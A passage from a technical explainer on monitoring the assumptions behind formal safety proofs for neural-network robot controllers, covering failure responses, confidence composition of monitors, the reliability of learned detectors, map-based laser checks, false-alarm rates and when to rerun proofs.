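| A cell has been blocked for more than ten minutes | Send staff and suspend delivery promises that depend on it | Clear the cell, or update the map and rerun its checks |
| Someone opens the gate while robots are moving | Stop every robot in the area | Confirm that the area is empty and check all positions |
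| Pedestrian forecasts miss more often than the guarantee allows | Assume a maximum walking speed instead | Recalibrate with new recordings |
| The network's file of weights differs from the verified file | Keep the robot from starting | Verify the new file or restore the old one |

A robot's response to a failed assumption can't depend on that same assumption. If the laser is returning false distances, a recovery manoeuvre guided by the laser may steer the robot into a wall. Stopping needs only the brakes, although a stopped robot can hold up the fleet.

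The monitor also has to react early enough. At full speed, the racing car travels 24 centimetres between readings. If it heads straight for a wall, it crosses the 0.3-metre safety margin in an eighth of a second, so a monitor that waits for two bad scans in a row may react too late.

Some assumptions, such as the grip of the floor, can't be measured directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use the observations so far to estimate the probability that each assumption is true, then combine the estimates into one figure for the whole proof. One way is to multiply them, so eight assumptions with a probability of 0.99 each give about 0.92. Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent, but subtracting the eight chances of failure from 1 gives a lower limit of 0.92 even if they aren't.

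The tests used a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley and an underwater vehicle, both with neural network controllers. The combined figure from the monitors predicted safety failures better than any single monitor did. When that figure drops, the system could switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help.

The method works well only if breaking an assumption usually leads to danger. If engineers verified a robot only for perfectly accurate sensors, the monitor would sound an alarm almost all the time, since no real sensor is perfect. The proof has to cover ordinary imperfections before monitoring its assumptions is useful.

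### Whether the monitors can be trusted

Many monitors are themselves unverified learned components. For example, detectors for inputs that differ from the training data are often neural networks. Adding an unverified network to a planner that nobody can verify doesn't produce a proof. Even the probability estimates of Ruchkin and colleagues need calibration on past data, so they can become unreliable when conditions change, which is when the operator needs them most.

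These detectors also check for the wrong boundary. They test whether an input is familiar, but as the two-input network showed, an unfamiliar input can be inside the verified domain and a familiar one outside it. Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar point, noting that it isn't clear how far an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a proof that a car won't collide.

Many assumptions are simple enough to check directly. A program can check whether an input is in the verified region of the two-input network with four comparisons, two for the load and two for the distance. Counting the robots, timing a blocked cell and comparing two files are just as easy. These checks need no training, and their code is short enough to verify by conventional methods.

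Assumptions about sensors are the difficult ones to check, because a robot can't tell from a false reading that it is false. The racing car's crashes involved such readings. An assumption must also be written down before it can be checked directly. Li and colleagues reviewed 423 assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that those about sensing and perception were often too vague and those about neural networks were rarely stated at all.

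A known map partly solves this problem. If the robot knows its position from another source, such as floor markers, it can predict each laser reading with the same formula the verifier used. An object that isn't on the map can only make a reading shorter. So a reading clearly longer than the map allows means that the beam was lost, the map is wrong or the position is wrong, each of which is a reason to stop. This check would probably have caught many of the missing beams in the hallway. It can't detect a reflective trolley that isn't on the map, which is another reason to keep a certified scanner and brakes underneath the learned planner.

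Learned detectors can still be useful if their alarms only ever make the robot more cautious and no proof relies on the absence of an alarm. The drawback is false alarms. If a detector raises one in every 1,000 decisions and a robot makes five decisions a second, the robot will stop 18 times an hour, and a fleet of 100 will have 1,800 stops an hour. Since safety doesn't depend on this detector, an operator could instead have the robot slow down, or require several alarms in a row before it stops.

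### Rerunning proofs after a change

To know what to rerun, the operator needs a record of what each proof used, including the map, the weights file, the number of robots, the braking distance and the version of the checker. When one of these changes, every proof that used it is suspended until someone reruns it. The record should also list calibration data and operating hours, which are easier to overlook because no program fails when they go out of date.

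The time needed for verification varies widely. Checking one of the Turtlebot networks for collisions takes seconds, so an operator could do it after every retraining, but the checks for endless turning took hours in 2022. The closed-loop proof for the racing car took about 53 hours of processor time for one of the 21-beam networks and more than 320 hours for the 41-beam network, although many processors can share the work. A change in the hallway's width would require repeating the entire computation.

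Engineers can avoid repeating some proofs by verifying a wider range of conditions from the start. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small blocks and try to verify each block separately. The blocks that pass become the assumption that the monitor checks during operation. If a worn tyre then increases the braking distance to another verified value, the proof still applies. But dividing each of four parameters into ten ranges already makes 10,000 blocks, and a wider range of conditions is more likely to include some under which the planner is unsafe.
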